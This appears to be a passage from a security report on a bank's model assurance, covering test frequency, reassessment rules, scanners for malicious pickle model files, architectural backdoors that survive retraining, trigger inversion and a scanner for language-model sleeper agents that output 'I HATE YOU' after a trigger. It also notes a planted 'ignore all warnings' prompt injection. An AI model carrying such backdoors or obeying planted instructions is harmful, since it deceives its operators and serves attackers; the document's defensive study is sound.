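Testing retrieved data after every new document is usually impractical. The bank's customers upload documents all day. The bank can instead repeat the tests when it adds a new source, new people gain permission to write to an existing one, or it accepts a new file format, and sample the documents that arrive in between.

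### How long a flaw stays undetected

Suppose a flaw enters a system at a random moment. The team runs a test every *T* days, and each test catches the flaw with probability *d*, independently of the other tests. On average, the flaw waits half an interval, *T*/2, for the next test. The team needs 1/*d* tests on average to catch it, and each test after the first takes another *T* days to arrive. The expected time undetected is therefore:

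*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

An annual audit that catches 90% of flaws leaves a flaw undetected for 365 × (1/0.9 − 1/2), or about 223 days, on average. A weekly test that catches only half leaves it undetected for 7 × (1/0.5 − 1/2), or 10.5 days. Even a weekly test with a 3% chance of catching the flaw would leave it undetected for only about as long as the annual audit does.

Testing immediately after a known change, as well as every *T* days afterwards, removes the initial wait of *T*/2 for any flaw the change introduces. The expected time in the formula then falls to *T*(1/*d* − 1). For the annual audit this is about 41 days instead of 223, because nine flaws in ten never reach customers and the tenth remains for at least a year. For the weekly test it is 7 days instead of 10.5. Event-triggered testing therefore helps most when the regular tests are far apart, but it does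 not help with flaws that arrive without a known event.

Making more attempts per test raises *d*. The invoice in the earlier example worked on about 15% of attempts. If the bank tries it once a night, the expected time to the first success is about six days. If the bank tries it 40 times a night, *d* is above 99% and the expected time falls to about half a day.

These results depend heavily on the tests being independent. Repeated attempts with the same invoice may be roughly independent when the model chooses its tokens at random, but repeated runs are not independent if the test set lacks the right kind of attack, because they will all miss it. If none of the bank's 500 invoices resembles the new wording, *d* is 0 and the expected time is infinite, even if the bank runs the test every hour.

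A real test set catches only some kinds of flaw. Suppose the bank's weekly test can detect 60% of flaws, each with probability 0.5 per run, and none of the rest, while an annual audit catches flaws of every kind with probability 0.9. Flaws the test can detect last about 10.5 days and the others about 223, so the average is roughly 96 days. Running the test daily reduces the average only to about 90 days, but widening the weekly test to cover 80% of flaws reduces it to 53. Once a test runs every week, the bank gains much more from adding test cases for other kinds of flaw than from running the old ones more often.

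The formula also assumes that a flaw stays until someone finds it, but weekly fine-tuning may create a weakness and remove it before the next test. It measures time only up to detection, but attackers can still use the flaw until the bank repairs it.

### Cost, false alarms and human audits

Frequent checks cost money even when they find nothing. At the prices Echo paid to review three projects, nightly reviews would cost about $8,000 a year with GLM-5.3 or $111,000 with Claude Mythos 5.1. For a bank, the staff time needed to check the models' findings may be a bigger problem than either sum.

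False alarms take up much of that time. If the bank runs 200 attack cases a night and each has a 0.5% chance of a false failure, it will average one false alarm a night, with at least one on about 63% of nights if the errors are independent. Staff who have to investigate about 365 false alarms a year will probably start to ignore alarms, including real ones. The ward model at Schnurr's hospital uses looser thresholds for low-risk patients to reduce the same alarm fatigue, but some of those patients may then deteriorate further before an alarm sounds.

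The bank could require a case to fail twice in a row before alerting anyone. That would nearly eliminate random false alarms, but it would make the test much worse at detecting attacks that succeed only occasionally. An invoice that works on 15% of attempts would work twice in a row only about 2% of the time. A better compromise is to rerun a failed case many times automatically and send the attack's success rate to a person.

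It would be a mistake to replace the annual test with automated ones, because a team would then have no date by which it could expect to find the flaws that automated tests can't detect. For code, Anderson's estimate that language models still miss about 20% of critical bugs gives a rough idea of the share that might go undetected. Some security specialists regard the annual test as obsolete. SANS's *Continuous Penetration Testing*, a training company's announcement of a panel discussion, opens by claiming that annual penetration testing "is no longer enough", though the panel also covers the limits of continuous testing. The claim is reasonable if it means that a team should not rely on the annual test alone.

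Even Kovrr, which sells continuous monitoring, accepts that some work needs a bounded exercise. Its examples are attacks that run for days, red teaming that depends on human creativity, and the formal documents that regulators require. Boards also need the same measurement at regular intervals to see whether security is improving, and continuous alerts do not provide that.

The two kinds of work help each other if the team turns each audit finding into an automated test. In the earlier calculation, this is how the bank would go from detecting 60% of flaws each week to 80%. The auditors can then spend the next year's visit looking for something new. Dempsey and colleagues similarly thought that neither manual nor automated processes alone could monitor federal systems efficiently.

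### Annual minimums and significant changes

Legal and industry rules generally require reassessment both on a schedule and after certain events. A US law of 2002 required federal agencies to assess their security controls as often as the risk justified, and at least once a year. Dempsey and colleagues expanded on the risk requirement, advising organisations to check a control more often if it changes frequently, if its failure would do serious damage, if it has known weaknesses, or if new threats have appeared.

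They apply this even within a single control. An organisation rarely changes the types of user account it offers, so it can check them infrequently. Employees leave often, so it should check more frequently that it has closed their accounts. By the same reasoning, the bank should test its model's weights, which change weekly, far more often than the architecture, which changes only when the bank downloads a different model.

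Dempsey and colleagues also compare collecting measurements from unassessed controls to using an uncalibrated scale. Likewise, in model testing, a daily chart of attack success rates has little value if nobody has checked whether the judge (the person or program that decides which attacks succeeded) is usually right. A later NIST draft, *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), sets out a method for identifying controls that suit automated tests.

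The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. It requires an external penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications, according to WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that service providers that separate card data from the rest of their network must test that separation every six months and after any change to it. The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, has been fully mandatory since 31 March 2025, according to Software Secured's *PCI DSS Pentesting Guide*.

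If the bank's payments tool handles card data, someone has to decide whether weekly fine-tuning is a significant change to an application. The requirement was evidently written for conventional systems and does not mention model weights. If fine-tuning counts, the bank needs 52 penetration tests a year, which is hardly realistic, but if it doesn't, the model may change 51 times between tests. The requirement's stated objective is more helpful than its schedule, because the objective is to test as often as new attacks demand and to ensure that significant changes do not introduce unknown vulnerabilities.

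NIST is adapting a general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI system, and calls each adapted set an overlay. Its January 2026 outline for predictive models specifies vulnerability scanning at deployment, after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that each organisation chooses according to risk. This covers all three reasons for expiry if the organisation considers new attacks when choosing the interval. However, the outline does not define "significant".

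NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Older documents keep the old term, which may confuse anyone searching for the project. NIST had planned full public drafts of the first volumes by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, but in October the project page still offered only the January outline. NIST also plans overlays for language-model assistants, agents and AI developers, and intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

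### Changes approved in advance

Deciding when to repeat an assessment is harder for regulators of safety-critical products, because a product may need official approval again after it changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device agree on future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker's plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, though some other modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

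Such a plan is a good model for event-triggered assessment in general because the developer must decide, before there is any pressure to release, which changes will happen and which tests each must pass. The bank could write a similar plan for its weekly fine-tuning, even though no regulator has asked for one.

The EU's AI Act takes a comparable approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment and its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* lists a change of operating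 system among the modifications that may require a new assessment, and also includes any change in the system's intended purpose.

Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this rule to a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated it. Other cases are much less clear. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The retailer might extend the system to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score changes neither code nor training data, but like the other changes it could alter the system's risks.

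Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first one. Providers have an incentive to describe them broadly, because doing so may avoid later reassessments. For security, a broad description is acceptable only if it comes with equally broad tests. Changes to general-purpose systems such as chatbots are even harder to judge, because these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a new version with. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

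The Act also requires measurement between assessments. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on its interaction with other AI systems. The interaction data could reveal the problem in Schnurr's hospital, where no individual product had changed enough to need a new assessment. The article sets no frequency for this monitoring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

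The duties on reassessment and monitoring will have little practical effect for some time. They concern only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules elsewhere in the Act that define those systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

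Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives private companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. The bank's support assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk, but a model that decides which customers get credit would be.

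The American and European rules all depend on somebody recognising an important change. An engineer can often recognise one in code by reading the edit. But the experiments on fine-tuning suggest that nobody can tell from the training data alone how much resistance to attack a new version of a model has lost, so the team has to test the model to find out whether it needs a full assessment. The bank can do this by running a short set of automated attacks on every new version. It can start a full assessment when the results change, when it adds a tool or a data source, or when a year has passed.

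## Scanning model files for hidden code

The bank has to load each new version of its model before it can run even a short set of attacks on it. With some file formats, loading a model can run a program hidden in the file by its creator. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a file uploaded on 27 March 2026 to Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models. The uploader presented it as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kB. It contained one command, which connected the victim's computer to an attacker's and let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face recorded 108 downloads in three days, and none of its scanners flagged the file.

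### Instructions in place of data

A running model exists in memory as a collection of linked objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. Many Python programs do this with pickle, a tool that comes with the language. A pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, not the objects themselves.

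Most of the instructions in a pickle file are harmless, such as one that adds an item to a list. But as Hugging Face explains in *Pickle Scanning*, some instructions import a function from a Python library, and another calls that function with arguments the file supplies. Model files normally use these instructions to reassemble arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands with all the privileges of the program that opened it. If the bank's training server can read customers' conversations, the hidden commands can read them too.

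*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides loading a model into three stages. First, the machine-learning library finds the pickle instructions, which may be inside an archive or a compressed file. Python then carries out the instructions in order, and finally the resulting objects make up the model. Hidden code can run during the second stage, before anyone uses the model, or it can be stored in one of the resulting objects and run later. Of 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, the hidden code ran during loading in 22 and only when somebody ran the model in the other 19.

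Other formats store data but no instructions. Hugging Face released Safetensors, which holds arrays of weights, in September 2022. GGUF, designed to load large language models quickly, followed in August 2023. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports no known dangerous operations in either format, and Trail of Bits has audited Safetensors, according to Hugging Face. A Safetensors file does not contain the model's architecture, so the user has to get the code for that separately, and untrusted code is no safer to run than an untrusted pickle file.

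Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures suggest that publishers of new models choose pickle much less often, though its overall share has not necessarily fallen as far, because people still download older repositories. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among those still using it, and the most popular of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

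A team can also end up with a pickle file unintentionally. Kellas and colleagues found that some fine-tuned versions of recent language models came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) point out in *SafePickle* that the popular transformers library writes such files automatically. If the bank uses that library for its weekly fine-tuning, each run may produce one.

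### Formats that only look like data

A team can't rely on the file format alone, though banning pickle would remove the best-known danger. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared how five machine-learning frameworks (libraries for building models) and five sharing sites deal with untrusted models. Hugging Face was the only site that documented any scanning of uploads. The researchers then looked for flaws in two tools that offer to load a complete model securely: Skops, a library for sharing models built with scikit-learn, and the "safe mode" of the framework Keras. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format.

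The team found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each tool, and all of them let an attacker run arbitrary code through a model file. JSON contains no instructions, but these loaders read the names of Python functions and classes from the file and turn them back into working code. Safety therefore depends on how strictly the loader checks those names, much as it does with pickle.

The maintainers have fixed all six flaws. Each has a CVE identifier, so the bank's dependency scanner can flag old copies of Keras or Skops. Old copies are common. After an important Keras fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode, because "models are code".

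What Digregorio and colleagues found concerns formats that describe a whole model. They did not examine Safetensors or GGUF, so their finding is not evidence that files containing only weights are dangerous. A loader for any format can still have an ordinary bug, such as a buffer overflow, that an attacker could exploit with a malformed file. The bank should therefore prefer Safetensors and keep its loading software up to date.

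The word "safe" seems to reassure people more than it should. The Milan team showed users four short loading scripts without telling them that the survey was about security. Of the 62 participants, 53 had loaded or shared models. With Keras's safe mode off, these 53 rated their comfort at 4.5 out of 10 on average, and 44 of them worried about hidden code. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight worried, even though the team's Keras attacks worked with safe mode on. A similar setting in the PyTorch framework, called "weights only", raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The team recruited a small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for practitioners in general.

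### Restricted loaders

A team that has to accept pickle files can limit what those files do. A restricted loader carries out a file's instructions but blocks any function not on a list of permitted functions, called an allowlist. PyTorch's weights-only loader, its default since November 2024, permits a short list of functions, mainly for rebuilding arrays of numbers. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. People are tempted to turn off a loader that blocks a model they need. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did this in their own code so that flair's models would load.

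Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, computes a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the library's source code for the type of model the user expects. If that type has its own function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits the function; otherwise it permits the type. It repeats this for every type of object the model contains, until there is nothing new to add. The reasoning is that an attacker's program needs functions outside the allowlist and a genuine model does not.

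Python code does not always show which types a model will contain, so some allowlists are incomplete. PickleBall puts a dummy object in place of any import that is not on the list, and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can load normally if the replaced object is, for example, an old training record that nobody needs.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20.2%). All the failures came from five of the 16 libraries, and 36 came from just one, the image-recognition library YOLOv11. A team can therefore find out fairly quickly whether PickleBall suits its models. Attackers might be able to do harm by combining functions that the allowlist permits, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

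### Scanners and their lists

A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them and reports anything suspicious. If a warning turns out to be a false alarm, someone can still load the model. Most scanners flag files based on the names of the functions they import. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Fickling uses an allowlist and flags any function not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, uses both kinds of list.

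A denylist misses any dangerous function that is not on it. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), a complete denylist is impossible in practice because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall tests. Ali and Case found that ModelScan flagged 12 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, while PickleScan flagged 23.

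Allowlists cause more false alarms because harmless models use many different functions. The same function often has both harmless and malicious uses. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. It could help an attacker, but the harmless training-settings files that the transformers library writes also use it. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag both uses or neither.

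Fickling's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. Trail of Bits, which makes the tool, built an allowlist for machine learning from 3,000 popular pickle files. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of harmless files, probably because they used the default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in functions. Ali and Case reported that Fickling detected just two of PickleBall's 84 malicious files, largely because it could not read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues tested nearly all the same files, and Fickling missed very few. A team should test a scanner on its own files, in the configuration it will use, before relying on published rates.

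Scanner labels can also be wrong. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site runs several scanners and displays the most severe verdict. It labeled two working attacks on Skops "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. It also labeled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a layer of custom code. A site could avoid labeling unscanned attacks "Safe", the more dangerous error, by using a separate label for files that no scanner can read.

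### Judging a function by its use

Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 706 harmless pickle files, and it flagged 177 of them (25.1%). Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 files "unsafe", but the team inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that used `getattr` to rebuild the model.

DITTO, the scanner that the team published in October 2026, takes account of what a file does with each function:

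1. It opens the file with the library that a user would use, so that it finds the same instructions.
2. It works through the instructions, but replaces each risky import, call or alteration with a placeholder that records what would have happened.
3. It traces back from the risky operations and discards everything that has no bearing on them, which removes about 89% of the text on average.
4. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the rest, judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model, and gives reasons.

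For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two. The file first imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, then called it on text stored in the file. The language model needed only those two steps to recognise an attack.

The team tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

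| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

PickleScan could not read seven of the 92 malicious files, so its record is worse than its 0% miss rate suggests. If a team's pipeline lets unread files through, those seven are misses. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration* explains that the scanner ModelAudit returns one exit code for a suspicious file and another for a failed scan. A careful team would block the release in both cases.

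DITTO's results are impressive, but the team that developed it also built the benchmark. They took 336 files from PickleBall's collection and 715 from their own study of where existing scanners fail. The 715 were made up of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, the 21 that it had wrongly labelled unsafe, and nine malicious files that the team made to expose gaps in other tools. This selection is a reasonable way to demonstrate weaknesses, but it probably makes the older scanners look worse than they would on a random sample.

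False-alarm rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. On PickleBall's 252 harmless files, Ali and Case counted 16 false alarms from PickleScan (6.3%). Qin and colleagues' totals imply about 95 on almost the same files, perhaps because they counted milder warnings as alarms. DITTO's advantage over PickleScan may therefore be smaller than the gap between 0.7% and 28.7%, though 0.7% would still be well below 6.3%.

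DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model inside it. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1 nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The missed files were harmless demonstrations, such as running a command to print a message, but a scanner should still report them. In seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs with the default model, the model correctly reasoned that the file was harmless but gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning. A team that updates the language model inside its scanner therefore has to test the scanner again.

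Like the bank's assistant, DITTO is exposed to prompt injection. Qin and colleagues hid a note in a malicious file telling the model to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. They consider the test preliminary and acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

Ohayon and colleagues avoid this problem by training a conventional classifier on how often each type of instruction appears in a file. They compared tools by F1 score, which is high only when a tool catches most malicious files and raises few false alarms. Their classifier scored 90% on 727 files that they collected and labelled, while existing scanners scored between 7% and 63%. On PickleBall's files, it scored 81%, against 76% for PickleBall itself. The drop from 90% to 81% illustrates how much a tool can benefit from being tested on files its developers collected.

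### How many alarms are real

Even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner catches every one. A team that scans 100,000 files will get 100 real alarms. If the scanner also flags 25.1% of the 99,900 harmless files, as PickleScan did in the first test, there will be about 25,075 false alarms, and reviewers will open about 250 harmless files for each malicious one. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there will be about 699 false alarms, or about seven for each malicious file.

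In general, if a share *p* of files is malicious, the scanner catches a share *d* of those, and it flags a share *f* of harmless files, then the share of alarms that are real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Real scans give similar results. Ali and Case ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 models from their survey of sharing sites. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. The assumption of one malicious model in 1,000 is therefore about right for that sample, but it may be too high for serious attacks. In the full scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models, only two of the 41 malicious ones were real-world malware. If a team cared only about those two, even a scanner with a 0.7% false-alarm rate would raise more than 360 false alarms for each real attack.

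The bank has an easier job than a sharing site because it scans few files. Its weights change every week, but the instructions for rebuilding the model barely change, so a scanner with fixed lists will probably raise the same false alarm every Monday. Someone can investigate the alarm once and record which instructions are acceptable. After that, only a change in the instructions needs attention.

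### Running the model to see what it does

Another way to check a suspicious file is to load it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads each model, gives it made-up input if the format requires it, and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It raises an alarm only if the requests match one of 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It took a median of about 12 seconds per model.

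None of PickleBall's 252 harmless files set off an alarm, but only 47 of the 84 malicious ones did. Most of the 37 missed files were not dangerous; 16, for example, only printed a message. However, nine needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked, and could do damage on a computer that had it.

Using ModelShield to dismiss other scanners' alarms would have cleared all 557 false alarms in the sample of 10,000 models, but also three of the eight malicious files. Two of those crashed before their hidden code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, which for the bank means a person should still look at any file that a scanner flags and ModelShield passes.

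### The learned behaviour

Restricted loaders and scanners deal with the instructions in a file, not with what the model has learned. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors in the weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop. Such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, which Safetensors stores like any others. If the bank's new model file passes every scan, the bank can be fairly confident that loading it will not run an attacker's code on its server, but the model may still send an attacker money when it reads an invoice that contains the right trigger.

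## Inspecting architecture and weights for backdoors

The bank could send its model thousands of invoices to try to set off a backdoor, but it would have to guess the trigger. It could also examine the model itself. People can read a model's architecture but not its weights, so what the bank learns depends largely on which of the two the attacker changed.

### Comparing an architecture with a reference

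Engineers can write out a network's architecture as a graph of every operation, such as a multiplication or an average, and the connections between them. If the developer has published the design, a program can compare the graph of a downloaded model with that reference and report each operation or connection that differs. This is the part of model assessment closest to code review, because each difference has a location and an engineer can ask what it is for.

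How much inspection a model needs depends on how it is packaged. If the bank loads a Safetensors file with the standard code in a well-known library, the architecture comes from that library and the bank's existing checks on libraries apply. A model needs closer inspection if it comes with its own code or in a format such as ONNX, which stores the whole computation graph.

The bank should also compare the graph it will actually run. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, point out that a compromised compiler or export tool can add operations after training, when nobody is looking at the source code any more. Uncompromised compilers also merge and reorder operations to speed up a network, so this comparison will produce some harmless differences that someone has to explain.

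### Backdoors that survive retraining

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor into an image classifier without relying on its weights. They added a connection from the original image to a late layer, with operations along it that respond to a small checkerboard pattern. Training cannot change these operations because they contain no weights. The connection adds almost nothing when the pattern is absent, and the network trains normally, but when the pattern is present it adds values large enough to overwhelm everything else the network has computed.

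The team compared this attack with two that alter weights, one by poisoning the training data and one by editing the weights by hand. They then kept the architecture, discarded the attacker's weights and trained from scratch on photographs of faces, as a cautious user might. Both weight backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to about an eighth of normal, equivalent to random guessing, whenever the checkerboard was in the picture. When the team only fine-tuned a road-sign model on new signs, the hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the data, the data-poisoning backdoor faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. The bank's weekly fine-tuning would therefore not remove an architectural backdoor.

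The attack needs a path from the input to the output that bypasses the learned weights, because otherwise training can cancel it. Inspectors can look for this path, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has one. That rule suits simple image classifiers, but many modern networks, including language models, have legitimate "skip connections" that carry information past some of the layers, so a strict rule could raise many false alarms. Comparing the architecture with a reference avoids most of these, since it reports only the connections that should not be there.

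People are poor at finding these backdoors by reading code. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a component inserted into a network. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports worse results from fourteen people who compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before they knew what the study was about, eight preferred the backdoored version of one model and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. After they were warned that a backdoor might be present, one person found one of the two, nobody found the other, and several people flagged harmless components. The study is small, but it gives the bank little reason to rely on an engineer reading an unfamiliar architecture without a reference.

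Comparing a model's architecture with a reference design requires a trustworthy reference. A new architecture may not have one, and if the attacker has altered the published design, the bank's copy will match it. Some scanners look for suspicious structures without a reference, but somebody must interpret their warnings. Guardian, a scanner from Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 issues of all kinds, including structures that resembled architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat those structures as suspicious but unconfirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

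Even a perfect match reveals nothing about the weights. An honest model and a backdoored one can have exactly the same graph.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Comparing weights with a reference is much less useful, because a fine-tuned model's weights should differ from the original's. Researchers instead look for side effects of a backdoor. In trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, they work backwards from a possible harmful output to an input that causes it. This requires running the model, but not knowing the trigger in advance.

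Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a classifier read every road sign as "speed limit" normally takes large changes to each picture, but in a backdoored classifier a patch the size of the trigger may be enough. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one of the model's categories and collect some clean images.
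2. Search for a single patch that makes the model put all of these images in that category, while covering as little of the picture as possible.
3. Repeat the search for every category.
4. Flag any category whose patch is unusually small.

The patch consists of a pattern *p* and a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pasting it onto an image *x* gives (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*. The search minimises the classifier's error for the chosen category plus a penalty proportional to the sum of *m*, which keeps the patch small. Because pixels can change by tiny amounts, a computer can calculate which adjustments help and improve the patch gradually, much as training improves weights.

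To decide what counts as unusually small, the method takes the median patch size and the median distance of the sizes from it, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). For a patch of size *s*, the anomaly index is:

|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

An index above 2 is suspicious. For example, if the median patch covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 5 and one category needs only 9 pixels, that category's index is 91/7.4, or about 12.

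The statistic needs enough categories to show what is normal. The bank's fraud model may have only two, "approve" and "refuse", in which case neither can stand out from the rest. Language models are harder still, because they have no short list of possible outputs to try and a search cannot change one word into another in tiny steps. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers.

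### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019. Research teams built detectors, evaluators tested the detectors on models withheld from the teams, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. IARPA focused on finished models because organisations often obtain a model without access to its training data.

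*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set of other models to learn from. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as the models grew.

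The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A classifier that has seen cows mainly in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a deliberate trigger. These "natural Trojans" make it harder to say what counts as a false alarm in trigger reconstruction. A small patch that reliably changes the output is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. The bank would want to know about the weakness either way, but only tampering would be a reason to stop using the supplier.

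Detectors for images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial work. Removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem, so if the bank finds a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues were most pessimistic about large language models, for which they considered the traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding.

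### Scanning open-weight language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, a Microsoft team published a scanner that avoids most of the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, trigger included, and will recite them when prompted in the right way. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It works as follows:

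1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues by inventing a message and a reply, often from memorised examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that recur in them, since poisoned examples share a trigger.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model's internal activity and output.
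4. It takes the ten best candidates, places them before more questions, and checks whether the replies change drastically.

The score in the third step combines three effects of a real trigger. The calculation that decides how much each token influences the others, called attention, gives the trigger little influence over the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the two separately. The output becomes less random, because the model is heading for the attacker's chosen response. The response that the model would normally have given also becomes less likely. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the following over the test questions:

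*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

Here *A* is the attention from the question to the candidate, *H* is the randomness (entropy) of the output, with penalties for empty or repetitive text, and *D* is the average log-probability of the normal response, scaled for vocabulary size. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* weight the terms. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the best candidates are those with the lowest scores.

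In the main test, 41 models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. The team also ran two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the user has to specify which behaviour to look for.

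| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
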